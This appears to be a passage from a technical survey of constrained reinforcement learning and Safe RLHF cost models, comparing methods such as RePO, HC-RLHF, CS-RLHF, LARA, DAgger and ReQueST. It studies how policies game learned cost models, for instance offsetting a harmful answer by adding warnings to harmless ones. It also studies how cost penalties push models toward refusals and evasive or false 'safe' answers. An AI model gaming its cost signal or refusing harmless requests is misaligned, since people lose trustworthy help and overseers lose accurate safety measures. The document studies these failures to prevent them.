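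Tangri and Calliess compared four methods on three simulated tasks, each with a deliberately optimistic training simulator and 20 training runs. The lifetime error was 7.5%, plus 2.5% for the chance that the first policy was unsafe. Dejavu met its lifetime guarantee on all three tasks. An older method with a similar test was also safe but hardly improved on its first policy. CPO, which trained directly in the target environment, earned the most reward but often deployed policies that were over budget.

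SPiDR was also safe but earned less reward than Dejavu, though each method had a different advantage. Tangri and Calliess tuned SPiDR's penalty to each target environment, which a designer could not do before seeing the real system. Dejavu could use up to 10 million steps of data from the target environment, while SPiDR used none.

A bad simulator can't invalidate Dejavu's guarantee, but it produces candidates that need more data or never pass. The guarantee does require that the candidate not learn from the current baseline's data, and that it resemble the baseline closely enough to keep the weights below a fixed cap. The test cuts off weights above the cap and can then underestimate cost. The real dynamics must also stay the same, so a policy that passed on a dry floor isn't certified for a wet one. This is a demanding condition for a guarantee meant to last a system's lifetime.

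### When the cost itself changes

Most constrained agents learn a critic that combines two things, where an action leads and how much harm occurs there. If the harm changes, the critic has to relearn both. Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, keep them separate. Their method, SafeDSR, describes each step by a list of learned features φ(s,a) and predicts the discounted total of those features after each action, M(s,a). If the cost of a step is a weighted sum of its features, w·φ(s,a), then the future cost of an action is:

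Q_C(s,a) = w·M(s,a)

When the harm changes, the agent only has to learn new weights w. Suppose the features record which zone a robot is in, and an action leads to 2 discounted steps in an aisle and 5 in a loading bay. If each step in the loading bay costs 1, the action costs 5. If the danger moves to the aisle, the same prediction gives a cost of 2. But M describes where the old policy goes, so the agent must also relearn M if its behaviour changes a lot.

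Girstl and colleagues trained an agent to walk around a diamond-shaped costly area in a two-dimensional maze, then replaced the diamond with a larger square. The agent adapted its route quickly, even when it updated only the reward and cost weights. In a harder test, they swapped the safe and costly areas, so the agent had to walk where it had learned not to. It still found a way through, although its features were less reliable there because it had rarely visited those areas. Pretraining the features on random observations of the whole maze generally helped.

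The paper presents these results mainly as plots of the agent's paths, because a new layout changes the task's difficulty and makes rewards hard to compare. With fixed costs, SafeDSR reached the goal within budget more often than the other algorithms in mazes with two or three rooms, but Girstl and colleagues had tuned SafeDSR and ran the others with default settings. They also caution that successor features are hard to scale to complex environments, where a weighted sum of learned features may describe costs poorly.

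SafeDSR shortens the time between receiving new cost labels and acting on them, but the labels have to come from another source. When the corridor becomes a hospital ward, the robot continues at full speed until a person or a sensor reports the new harm. If the features do not distinguish the ward from an ordinary corridor, no weights can make the robot slow down only in the ward.

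## Harmfulness cost models in constrained language model training

No sensor can measure the harm in a written answer, so the cost labels for a language model have to come from human judgement. A cost model is trained on these labels, and whether the constraint limits real harm depends on how well that model scores prompts and phrasings that were not in the labelled data.

### How Safe RLHF measures harm

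In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is then trained to earn more reward. A single preference has to cover both helpfulness and harm, which often conflict. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) separated the two and turned harm into a constraint.

Crowdworkers first marked each answer safe or unsafe. An answer counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as privacy violation, self-harm and misinformation about laws or safety. The workers then ranked answers to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They agreed with each other slightly more often on these separate questions (69.0% for helpfulness and 66.5% for safety) than on a single overall preference (61.7%), but they still disagreed on about a third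 of the safety judgements.

The cost model gives each answer y a number C(y). For a pair in which workers ranked y₁ as more harmful than y₂, the loss is:

−log σ(C(y₁) − C(y₂)) − log σ(s₁C(y₁)) − log σ(s₂C(y₂))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and s is +1 for an answer marked harmful and −1 for one marked harmless. The first term trains the model to rank the two answers and depends only on the difference between their costs, so adding 5 to every cost would leave it unchanged. The other two terms fix the zero point by pushing the costs of harmful answers above zero and those of harmless answers below it. A harmful answer adds 0.13 to the loss through its sign term if its cost is 2, and 2.13 if its cost is −2.

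Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to have a cost of zero or less. Because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee this for all possible answers, they limited the average instead:

maximise average R(y) subject to average C(y) ≤ d

R(y) is the learned reward for helpfulness. A Lagrange multiplier enforces the limit, and a further penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point.

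### Three rounds of training and red-teaming

Dai and colleagues started with Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model with 7 billion parameters. In each round, they collected and labelled answers from the current model, trained new reward and cost models, and then trained the language model against them. Before the second and third rounds, researchers attacked the model to find prompts that still drew harmful answers, and added those prompts to the data. The budget d was 0 in the first round, and lowering it to −3 in the other two created a safety margin.

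Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca's answers to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% after the third round of training. Human ratings of helpfulness also rose. Because people judged the answers, this is good evidence that constraining a learned cost can reduce real harm. However, the evaluation included a tenth of the prompts from each round of attacks, so it partly measured success against the kinds of attack that training had targeted.

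The first cost model correctly classified 95.6% of test answers as safe or unsafe, but the models for the later rounds classified only 84.5% and 85.9% correctly. By then, training had removed much of the obvious harm and researchers had added harder prompts. Either change could explain the drop.

Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100, in place of the multiplier. The extreme weights improved one objective but worsened the other, and the moderate ones did worse than Safe RLHF on both. Replacing the cost model with the raw output of a safety classifier reduced harm much less than using the cost model did.

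Later research has mostly replaced parts of this design rather than all of it. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) uses the same multiplier update for models that also take images. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compared Safe RLHF with several newer methods, including its own, and Safe RLHF still gave the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness. The main tests used models with 3 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence of how Safe RLHF would perform on the largest current models.

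### Averaging over prompts

Suppose a model answers four prompts under a budget of −3. The table lists invented values for the learned cost of its answers under two policies.

| Prompt | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe | −4 | −8 |
| Travel advice | −4 | −8 |
| Homework | −4 | −8 |
| Building a weapon | −4 | 12 |
| Average cost | −4 | −3 |
| Average of max(0, cost) | 0 | 3 |

Both policies meet the budget, but the second gives a harmful answer to the last prompt. It offsets that answer by lowering the cost of three answers that were already harmless, perhaps by adding warnings to them. If the weapon instructions gain more reward than the warnings lose, training will push the model toward the second policy. The car that idled in an empty car park to offset later near misses used the same loophole.

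Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this "safety compensation". Their method, RePO, requires every answer to have a cost of zero or less, which is the same as requiring the last row of the table to be zero. In each batch, RePO trains answers that meet this requirement for reward alone, and the others for reward minus the cost multiplied by a weight λ. This weight never falls, and it rises in proportion to the average of max(0, cost), up to a fixed cap. The model therefore no longer benefits from adding warnings to a harmless recipe.

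In one experiment, the starting model already met the average constraint, although the cost model scored nearly half its answers as harmful. Further training under that constraint did not reduce the number of answers scored as harmful, but RePO did. The next table compares complete training runs, with reward changes measured relative to the starting model. SACPO trains directly on preference pairs.

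| Starting model and method | Reward change | Average cost | Harmful by learned cost | Harmful by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, untrained | – | 6.24 | 56.0% | 76.3% |
| with Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 9.4% | 48.8% |
| with SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 19.3% | 40.5% |
| with RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 3.9% | 28.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B, untrained | – | 7.51 | 58.4% | 78.0% |
| with Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 23.3% | 54.1% |
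| with SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 46.3% | 75.1% |
| with RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 8.5% | 31.4% |

With Safe RLHF, the Llama model easily met the constraint on average cost, yet almost a quarter of its answers had a positive cost. RePO reduced that share by nearly two-thirds. This gain may partly reflect a stronger penalty overall, because RePO also lowered the average cost considerably. The Alpaca results are a fairer test because the two methods ended with similar average costs, and RePO still produced fewer than half as many answers that the cost model scored as harmful. GPT-4 also rated the RePO models safer, so the improvement was not limited to the cost model's scores.

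Per-answer limits leave no margin for errors in the cost model, because an answer with a cost of −0.1 counts as fully safe. The cap on λ also means training could favor a harmful answer if its reward were high enough.

### Lower measured harm from useless or harmful answers

A refusal usually has a low cost whatever the prompt, so only the reward for helpfulness discourages it. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) tested this incentive to refuse by fixing the weight on cost at 30. The paper's cost model then scored every answer as safe, even for jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request to get past a model's safety training. Many of the answers also had low helpfulness scores. The paper reports this result as a scatter plot without a refusal rate, so readers can't tell how much of the loss in helpfulness came from refusals.

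XSTest measures refusal more directly. Its 450 prompts mix harmless questions that contain alarming words with harmful requests. Human judges found that a Safe RLHF model answered 221 of the harmless prompts and refused 179 of the harmful ones. The model of Pandit and colleagues, at its normal setting, answered 225 and refused 191. The newer model therefore refused more harmful requests without refusing more harmless ones. Pandit and colleagues do not give human counts for an unconstrained model, so these results do not show how many refusals the constraint itself caused.

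There is less evidence on vague answers. In a separate sample of 1,000 prompts, experts rated 53 of the newer model's 842 safe answers (6.3%) and 47 of Safe RLHF's 714 (6.6%) as unhelpful, but these counts do not separate vagueness from refusal. Two published examples show how evasive answers can pass as safe. When a novelist asked how a character could realistically pick a lock, the answer was that it can't be done without a lockpick and that one should call a locksmith. The new cost model scored this 0.05 on a scale from 0 (safe) to 1 (harmful). Another answer, which Pandit and colleagues label safe, claimed that nobody can launder money through a business because it is illegal. The claim is false, and misinformation about laws is one of the 14 harms in the original Safe RLHF labels.

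Wording can also change the score in the wrong direction. Safe RLHF's cost model gave the lockpick answer 0.80 and gave 0.70 to a refusal that called social engineering dangerous and unethical. Training against these scores would favour refusals that avoid naming the danger. To measure such errors, Pandit and colleagues scored the 1,000 answers from each language model with both cost models, then asked people to check the answers that passed.

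| Answers from | Cost model | Passed as safe | Of these, harmful according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Safe RLHF | 94 | 8 (8.5%) |
| Safe RLHF | New | 786 | 72 (9.2%) |
| New method | Safe RLHF | 230 | 13 (5.7%) |
| New method | New | 898 | 56 (6.2%) |

The old cost model rejected hundreds of safe answers, but the answers it passed were harmful about as often as those the new one passed. The eightfold difference in this experiment is in the number of answers passed as safe, although Pandit and colleagues describe their method as about eight times more efficient at identifying unsafe responses. They don't report how many harmful answers each cost model caught.

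The 94 figure is also surprisingly low. Peng and colleagues found that a Safe RLHF cost model passed 90.6% of a Safe RLHF model's answers. The two groups used different prompts and may have converted the scores differently, so the keyword problem may be smaller than it appears in the table.

A language model might also produce meaningless text that scores well. Peng and colleagues adjust the relative scale of reward and cost partly to prevent this, though they don't report how often it happens. Shorter answers might also lower the cost, since they have less room for words that raise it. Measuring that effect would require answers with the same content at different lengths, which these comparisons did not use.

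Harm that the labels don't cover is the hardest to measure. Safe RLHF scores one answer at a time, so it would probably miss a dangerous plan that a user obtains in harmless-looking pieces over several turns. Pandit and colleagues tested 120 unseen jailbreak prompts and counted 98 unsafe answers from Safe RLHF and 14 from their own model. However, they used their own cost model to judge the answers, and it had also guided their model's training. People would need to check the answers to show how much of the difference was real.

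Peng and colleagues' results suggest a similar gap. Safe RLHF reduced Alpaca's share of harmful answers by 83% according to the learned cost, but by only 36% according to GPT-4. For RePO, the reductions were 93% and 63%. The gap could arise because the cost model misses some harms, or because GPT-4 judged answers to a mostly different set of prompts, which may have been harder. Scoring the same answers with both the cost model and GPT-4 would distinguish between these explanations.

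### High-confidence constraints

Safe RLHF estimates average cost from samples, so a model may appear to meet the budget by luck. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address this sampling error with a method called HC-RLHF. During training, it requires:

average cost + K × (standard deviation of cost) ≤ d

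K depends on the required confidence, the batch size and the size of a later safety test on held-out prompts. With 90% confidence, batches of 64 answers and a test of 4,000, K is about 0.69. Like other Seldonian algorithms, HC-RLHF returns the trained model only if the test's upper bound on cost is within budget.

The standard deviation term also discourages some averaging over prompts. In the four-prompt example, the second policy has a standard deviation of 10, so its constrained quantity is −3 + 6.9 = 3.9, above the budget of −3. But K shrinks as batches grow, and the final test barely penalises spread. With 4,000 answers, the term would add only about 0.2 to the average cost, so a policy could pass with an average of −3.2 while a quarter of its answers were harmful.

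In 30 training runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, HC-RLHF never returned a model over budget. Thirty successes are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 9.5% (at 95% confidence), just within the promised 10%. In a separate test with a 3-billion-parameter model, GPT-4 rated HC-RLHF's responses as more harmless than Safe RLHF's on 46 of 100 new prompts and less harmless on 29, with ties on the rest.

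The success rate in the 30 runs is based on learned cost, whose meaning is less certain than in Safe RLHF. HC-RLHF trains its cost model only on rankings, without the sign terms that Safe RLHF uses to fix the zero point. A budget of zero therefore may not separate harmless answers from harmful ones.

The guarantee also assumes that users send the same mix of prompts after deployment as in testing. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that users may rephrase requests to avoid detection.

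### What "certifiable" certifies

CS-RLHF, the method of Pandit and colleagues, changes both the cost model and the penalty. Its cost model is a classifier trained on 2,500 answers labelled safe or unsafe, including harmless answers that contain sensitive words. Pandit and colleagues argue that rankings can outweigh the safe/unsafe labels in Safe RLHF's loss, because K answers to a prompt produce K(K − 1)/2 comparisons but only K labels. In their five-answer example, a harmless answer gets a positive cost because workers always ranked it as slightly more harmful than another harmless answer, which has a cost of −0.9.

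This calculation does not match the loss that Dai and colleagues published, which includes the labels of both answers in every pair. The number of label terms then grows as fast as the number of comparisons. For the answer in the example, the loss per pair is:

−log σ(C + 0.9) − log σ(−C)

It is lowest at C = −0.45, so the answer still counts as safe. The scores for the lockpick answer and the refusal are better evidence against the old cost model than this argument is.

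In place of an adjustable multiplier, CS-RLHF uses a fixed weight λ and maximises:

average reward − λ × max(0, average cost − d)

The maximum applies to the average cost, not to each answer's cost, so the averaging problem remains. Answers with costs of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 average 0.3, which is below a threshold of 0.5 and incurs no penalty. Pandit and colleagues say that their objective enforces safety only on average.

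Under the theorem behind the word "certifiable", the best policy for this objective exceeds the budget by at most ε if λ is at least R_max/ε, where R_max is the largest possible reward. The proof also requires the average reward to be non-negative. If rewards can be as low as −R_max, λ must be twice as large. If rewards ranged from 0 to 10, a tolerance of 0.05 would require a λ of 200. With λ at 30, the tolerance would be 0.33, so the average cost could reach 0.83 out of a maximum of 1. Pandit and colleagues chose λ by experiment, without using R_max, and 30 was already high enough to make many answers unhelpful.

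So the certificate covers the average learned cost of an ideally optimised policy, but not harm. Of the 1,000 answers, 898 passed the new cost model, but people judged 56 of those harmful, so at least 5.6% of the 1,000 were harmful despite the constraint. Pandit and colleagues also describe a version that picks the best of ten candidates and limits the cost of each returned answer. That limit relies on the same cost model, and they acknowledge that drawing more candidates may not lead to the best answer when the learned reward and cost contain errors.

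Human comparisons on 1,172 prompts suggest that CS-RLHF is a moderate improvement. It won 59% of comparisons with Safe RLHF on harmlessness and 54% on helpfulness, counting ties as half. It won 60% of comparisons with SACPO on helpfulness but only 52% on harmlessness. The tests changed the cost model and the penalty together, and Pandit and colleagues leave separating their effects to future work.

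### Training directly on preferences

Direct preference optimisation makes preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely, without reinforcement learning against a separate reward model. SACPO, which Akifumi Wachi and others introduced in 2024, applies it to safety and helpfulness in turn. SafeDPO, which Geon-Hyeong Kim and others introduced in 2025, solves the constrained problem by supervised learning on preference data.

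These methods do not repeatedly generate new answers and reward those that a cost model scores low, so training is less likely to find and reinforce harmful answers that the cost model misses. Any mistakes or gaps in the labels still affect the trained language model, and training does not reveal new kinds of harmful answers that it may give later.

Peng and colleagues' comparison provides some evidence for this difference. On Alpaca, Safe RLHF gave about half as many harmful answers as SACPO when judged by the learned cost, but more when judged by GPT-4 (48.8% against 40.5%). Optimising against the learned cost could cause this reversal. On Llama3.2-3B, however, Safe RLHF was safer by both measures, and SACPO hardly reduced harm. The two measures also used different prompts, which makes the Alpaca result harder to interpret.

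### Calibrating the multiplier at inference time

The most recent design, LARA, leaves the language model unchanged and calibrates λ, the weight on cost that is applied when the model generates answers. Chittepu and colleagues start from the policy that best balances reward (r), cost (c) and closeness to the original model. This policy multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp((r − λc)/β), where β controls how far the policy may move from the original model, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Its average cost never rises as λ increases, so LARA can sample answers to a small set of prompts and search for the lowest λ that meets the cost budget.

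Suppose the original model gives two answers equally often. The first has a reward of 3 and a cost of 2, and the second has a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. With β at 1 and no weight on cost, the first answer appears 88% of the time and the average cost is 1.64. Bringing the average down to a budget of zero requires a λ of about 0.9. The first answer, which is the harmful one, still appears a third of the time because the second answer's negative cost offsets its cost in the average.

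Adapting LARA to a new budget takes little computation because only λ has to change. LARA still constrains cost only on average and inherits the cost model's errors, and its calibration may fail if users' prompts differ from the calibration prompts. The theory applies to the policy above, which best-of-N sampling only approximates. Chittepu and colleagues call the calibrated weight a heuristic when it is used in methods that steer each word as the model writes.

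The test used 1,024 prompts from *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset of answers with separate labels for helpfulness and harm. The calibrated λ for Llama-3.2-3B was 0.6. Separate learned models scored the answers selected by best-of-N sampling, and harm was high with λ at zero and much lower at 0.6. Raising λ to 2.0 made the answers less helpful and only slightly safer.

When GPT-4o-mini judged the same three settings, its harmlessness ratings hardly differed. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge, whose helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the learned models. They think GPT-4o-mini was mostly rating overall quality and could not detect a tradeoff between helpfulness and harmlessness.

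That may be part of the explanation, but the same judge's harmlessness scores improved with λ for all three word-by-word methods, so it could detect at least some changes in harm. Another possible explanation is that best-of-N sampling selected answers that the learned cost models scored as safer but that were not much less harmful. The two cost models, one used to select answers and the other to evaluate them, came from closely related research and may share mistakes. Human labels for the answers at the three values of λ would show which explanation is right.

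## Retraining cost models on the states a policy visits

A policy trained against a cost model can end up spending much of its time in states that were rare in the model's training data. Engineers can respond by labelling the states that the policy now visits and retraining the cost model on them, as Safe RLHF did between its rounds. The loop has five steps:

1. Train a cost model on all the labels so far.
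2. Train a policy for reward, with that cost model as the constraint.
3. Run the policy, in a simulator if possible, and record what it does.
4. Ask people, or a program that can measure the harm, to label a sample of the recorded states.
5. Add the new labels to the old ones and return to step 1.

### Why labels from the policy's own states help

Suppose a blind spot contains 1% of the states in the original data but 40% of the states the optimised policy visits. If engineers label 1,000 states from each source, they will get about 10 examples of the blind spot from the original data and about 400 from the policy's visits. Getting 400 from the original data would take about 40,000 labels.

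The extra examples also have more influence on training. If the cost model gives each of these harmful states a 99% probability of being safe, each one adds 4.6 to the loss. Ten of them in a batch of 1,000 raise the average loss by only 0.046, so correcting them barely lowers it. Four hundred raise it by 1.84. Once the retrained model penalises these states, the policy no longer gains by visiting them.

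With more labels, the loop can find smaller blind spots. If a blind spot takes up 0.1% of the policy's visits, labeling 1,000 randomly chosen visits will miss it 37% of the time, and labeling 3,000 will miss it 5% of the time.

Engineers can reduce the number of labels they need by labelling only the states on which the models in an ensemble disagree. *DADAgger* (Haridas, Hamadeh and Dash, 2023) tested this on imitating an expert in a car-racing game and with a running robot. The method performed comparably to labelling every state and better than labelling a random selection, and it needed fewer expert labels than labelling every state. But the models can agree on a wrong answer, and the method would never request a label for those states. Engineers should therefore use some of their labels on a random sample of the states the policy visits.

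Engineers must also decide whether to continue training the old policy or start a new one. Continuing takes less compute, but the old policy's learned behavior may keep it away from other states where the cost model is wrong, which a new policy might visit.

### The argument behind DAgger

The case for labelling a learner's own states comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that if the learner has error rate ε in the states the expert visits, and each step costs at most 1, its total cost over T steps can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε. This is because one mistake can take the learner to states missing from the expert's demonstrations, where it may keep making mistakes until the end.

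If ε is instead the error rate in states that the copy itself visits, the extra cost over T steps is at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to future cost if the expert takes over afterwards. With T = 100, ε = 0.001 and u = 5, the extra cost is at most 10 when ε is measured in the expert's states and at most 0.5 when it is measured in the copy's.

DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation) trains a policy to imitate an expert. In each round, the policy acts while the expert supplies the correct action for every state the policy reaches. The algorithm then retrains the policy on the data from all rounds so far. After the last round, it keeps whichever policy did best in validation.

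Ross and colleagues tested the method on a racing game in which a kart could fall off the track. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images. After 15 rounds, the kart never fell. A kart that learned only from the expert's driving did not improve with more data, because the expert's laps were all similar and did not show how to recover from a mistake. In a Super Mario game, the character that learned only from the expert often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped well before reaching them and never showed how to get free.

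A policy trained against a cost model isn't copying anyone, and optimisation steers it towards the model's errors. The argument still applies, because DAgger's proof uses results from online learning that hold even when an adversary chooses the data for each round. Let c_i be the cost model in round i, trained on all earlier rounds, and π_i the policy trained against it. For N rounds, those results give:

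average error of c_i on the states of π_i ≤ error of the best single model on all rounds + γ_N

The term γ_N shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows. The left side matters because it concerns the states that each optimised policy visits. If a cost model understates harm in those states by an average of 0.005 per step, a 1,000-step episode contains 5 units of unmeasured harm, however strong the optimisation was.

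The result is weaker for real cost models. It assumes a loss function with a single minimum, which neural networks do not have. It also limits only the average over rounds, so individual rounds can be much worse. It is of little use if no single model can fit all the data.

### A test with a learned constraint

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* used this kind of loop for a constrained agent. The cost model first learned from 18,000 labels on recorded trajectories. While the policy trained, the program labelled samples of its new trajectories, up to 2,000 in total, and retrained the cost model at intervals. The table gives the true cost per episode, with the return in brackets, for the full method and for a version that used only the recorded trajectories.

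| Task (budget) | Recorded trajectories only | With the policy's own trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Goal (20) | 22.7 (24.8) | 18.5 (23.4) |
| Push (35) | 37.5 (3.8) | 34.9 (3.2) |

The second stage brought the cost within budget in both tasks and slightly reduced the return. The improvement on Goal is larger than the spread between training runs, but the improvement on Push is not.

The new labels may not account for the whole effect, because the second stage also adjusts how far above the safety threshold training pushes unsafe trajectories. It does this until the share of trajectories the model flags matches the share labeled unsafe. A match is weak evidence of accuracy, since a model that flags ten harmless trajectories and misses ten harmful ones would also produce the right share. A program generated the labels from the true cost, so the experiment does not show how human labeling errors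 would affect the loop.

### Labelling behaviour before anyone tries it

If engineers label only what a policy has done, the harm has to happen first. They also learn nothing about places that the policy does not reach in training. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, avoid both problems by asking people to label imaginary behaviour. Their method, ReQueST, first trains a generative model on recorded behaviour, so that it can predict what follows each action. It then searches for the trajectory τ that maximises:

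J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

J(τ) measures how useful a label would be, and p(τ) is the probability that the generative model gives to the trajectory. The weight λ (not the Lagrange multiplier) controls how realistic the trajectory must be. ReQueST learns a single reward model that covers both the task and its dangers, and it runs the search with four versions of J:

- disagreement within an ensemble of reward models
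- high predicted reward, which exposes behaviour that the model overrates
- low predicted reward, which collects examples of danger
- distance from trajectories that already have labels

Searching for trajectories with high predicted reward is a form of adversarial training. The search does the same optimisation a policy would, but a person sees the result before any agent acts on it. With a separate cost model, the equivalent would be to search for trajectories with high reward and a learned cost within budget.

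Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST in a two-dimensional navigation task with a trap in the upper right corner. The agent started in the lower left corner during training and in the upper right corner during testing. ReQueST's reward model correctly classified every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap. A comparison method collected labels on the current policy's behaviour during training. Because that policy rarely went near the trap, the resulting reward model identified none of the unsafe states, and the agent failed in 75% of test runs.

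This shows that relabelling a policy's own states can miss a danger completely if the policy later starts somewhere else. The size of the advantage is less informative, because the researchers designed the task to separate the two methods and a program supplied perfect labels. In a car-racing game, where training and test conditions were alike, ReQueST did best when its search was limited to trajectories possible under the generative model. People may also find unrealistic trajectories hard to judge.

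Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, repeated the approach with human labellers. The agent had to collect three apples in a simulated arena without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena to provide data for the generative model. Rating 500 short clips of random imaginary behaviour took another 8 hours. The program then used the resulting reward model to generate 200 clips with very high or low predicted reward, which took 2 more hours to rate.

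Training the ReQueST agent involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than training a standard reinforcement learning agent, which fell more than 900 times before it learned to avoid the edge. All the falls during ReQueST's training were mistakes by contractors. The ReQueST agent collected two apples on average, while the standard agent collected all three.

In another version of the arena, the distance between two blocks determined a standard agent's reward, so the agent pushed the blocks apart and mostly ignored the apples. Only ReQueST's agents could do the task, because they learned from people's ratings of the clips instead of the distance between the blocks.

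The search for clips to label used gradient descent, whereas the deployed agent picked the best of 128 random plans. It makes sense for the labelling search to be the stronger of the two, because the agent is then less likely to run into errors that the search missed. But the good results may not hold for an agent that optimises harder. Performance levelled off at about 250 clips, but these were a mixture of random and optimised ones, so the experiment also doesn't show how much the optimised clips helped.

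### Counterexamples from a verifier

A program can search for a barrier function's errors and label them, because the barrier conditions are formulas that a computer can check. *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models* (2020) describes the basic loop. A network learns to satisfy the conditions at sampled states. A verifier then either proves that they hold everywhere or returns a counterexample, a state where they fail. The counterexample joins the training data, and the loop repeats. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024) also adds several points near each counterexample, so that the network corrects the whole neighbourhood instead of memorising one point.

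*Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Robust Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (Shakhesi, Katriniok and Heemels, 2025) explains how such a verifier can work. It encloses the states in a box and finds the action that best satisfies the barrier condition at the centre. If that action fails and the centre is in the supposed safe set, the centre is a counterexample. Otherwise, the verifier calculates a lower limit on how well the action satisfies the condition anywhere in the box. If the limit is high enough, the box passes. If not, the verifier splits the box in two and checks each half.

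Splitting could go on forever, so the verifier reports the centre of any very small unresolved box as a possible counterexample. It may therefore reject a valid barrier function, but it never approves an invalid one.

The method also allows for disturbances such as wind. If the barrier value changes by at most 2 per metre and a disturbance can move the robot by at most 0.05 metres, the predicted next value must exceed the usual requirement by 0.1.

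Repeating this loop can take a lot of computing time. Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, combine training and verification in one process. In their notation, the barrier function B must be positive in unsafe states and zero or less in starting states, and it must be falling wherever it equals zero. The program computes upper and lower limits on B over whole regions instead of its values at single points. For an unsafe region, the loss is:

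max(0, ε − lower limit of B)

Here ε is a small positive constant. If B lies between −0.2 and 1.3 in the region and ε is 0.01, the loss is 0.21, even if B is positive at every sampled point. Similar terms cover the other two conditions. When the total loss reaches zero, all three conditions hold in every state, so no separate verifier is needed. Kranzlmüller and colleagues report that the method scales well to systems with more dimensions.

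A proof is much stronger than finding no errors in a sample, but it depends on the designers' equations for how the system moves and on their list of unsafe states. If they forget to mark a region as unsafe, the verifier will find no counterexample there. The certificates of Kranzlmüller and colleagues also apply only to a system with fixed behaviour, so a retrained policy needs a new certificate. No such verifier exists for harm that only people can identify, such as harm in a written answer.

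### Labels that repeat the error

Relabelling cannot correct a mistake that the labellers share. Suppose they recognise the harm in only 120 of the 400 states from the blind spot and label the other 280 safe. If the states look alike, the retrained classifier will give each a 70% probability of being safe. With a threshold of 50%, it will still pass all of them, and 4,000 labels would give the same result. A threshold of 80% would reject them but cause more false alarms, and no threshold would help if the labellers never recognised the harm.

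Rahtz and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes people can recognise unsafe states, and they warn that future AI systems may find forms of tampering that people cannot recognise. The same problem arises when the labelling instructions omit a harm, even one the labellers would notice.

When a policy runs in the real world, harm also occurs before the cost model can be corrected. In the 40% example, the policy has already harmed somebody in 400 of the 1,000 states by the time the labels arrive. A learned simulator can prevent this only if it predicts the danger correctly. Rahtz and colleagues note that this is easier when danger approaches gradually, as it does near a cliff edge. A robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor goes from safe to unsafe almost instantly. They suggest training the simulator on minor accidents, such as dropping plastic cups, in the hope that its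 predictions will carry over to more serious ones.

### Forgotten and remaining blind spots

Retraining can also reopen old blind spots. Once the policy avoids a dangerous region, its new data contain no examples from it. If engineers retrain only on the latest data, the cost model may stop penalizing that region, and the policy may return to it. With two blind spots, repeated retraining could move the policy back and forth between them indefinitely.

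DAgger's practice of keeping all the data makes this less likely, and MICE's memory of harmful states has a similar effect for a cost critic. But the old examples still become a smaller share of the data. After the two samples in the earlier example, 410 of 2,000 labels (20.5%) come from the blind spot. After ten more rounds that add none, those 410 make up 3.4% of 12,000 labels. Engineers can give the old examples more weight or test each new model on them separately.

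When retraining closes one blind spot, the policy may move to another. Suppose safe behaviour earns a reward of 7, and exploiting four separate blind spots earns 10, 9, 8 and 6. The policy exploits the most rewarding one first, then the next, and switches to safe behaviour after three rounds of relabelling. Harm may stay equally high in all three rounds, so early rounds without improvement do not show that retraining is failing.

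The fourth blind spot remains because it earns less reward than safe behaviour, so the policy never visits it and generates no examples there to label. It does no harm until something changes the rewards. If a road closure reduces the reward for safe behaviour to 5, the policy will move to this blind spot, which earns 6. Engineers therefore need to run the loop again whenever they change the task or the reward, even if the cost model stays the same.

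### When to stop

The methods differ in how they choose what to label and when they stop.

| Method | What gets a label | Who supplies it | When the loop stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues | States that the learner visits | An expert | After a fixed number of rounds |
| Reddy and colleagues | Imaginary behaviour | A user | When the user is satisfied |
| Rahtz and colleagues | Random clips, then optimised ones | Contractors | After two rounds |
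| Li, Ruan and Geng | The current policy's trajectories | A program with the true cost | When policy training ends |
| Shakhesi and colleagues | Counterexamples | A verifier | When the verifier finds none, or at a time limit |

Verification rules out errors only if it finishes, and only in the conditions it checks. If a counterexample loop reaches its time or round limit first, errors may remain. *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* (2025), for example, limits its loop to 10 rounds.

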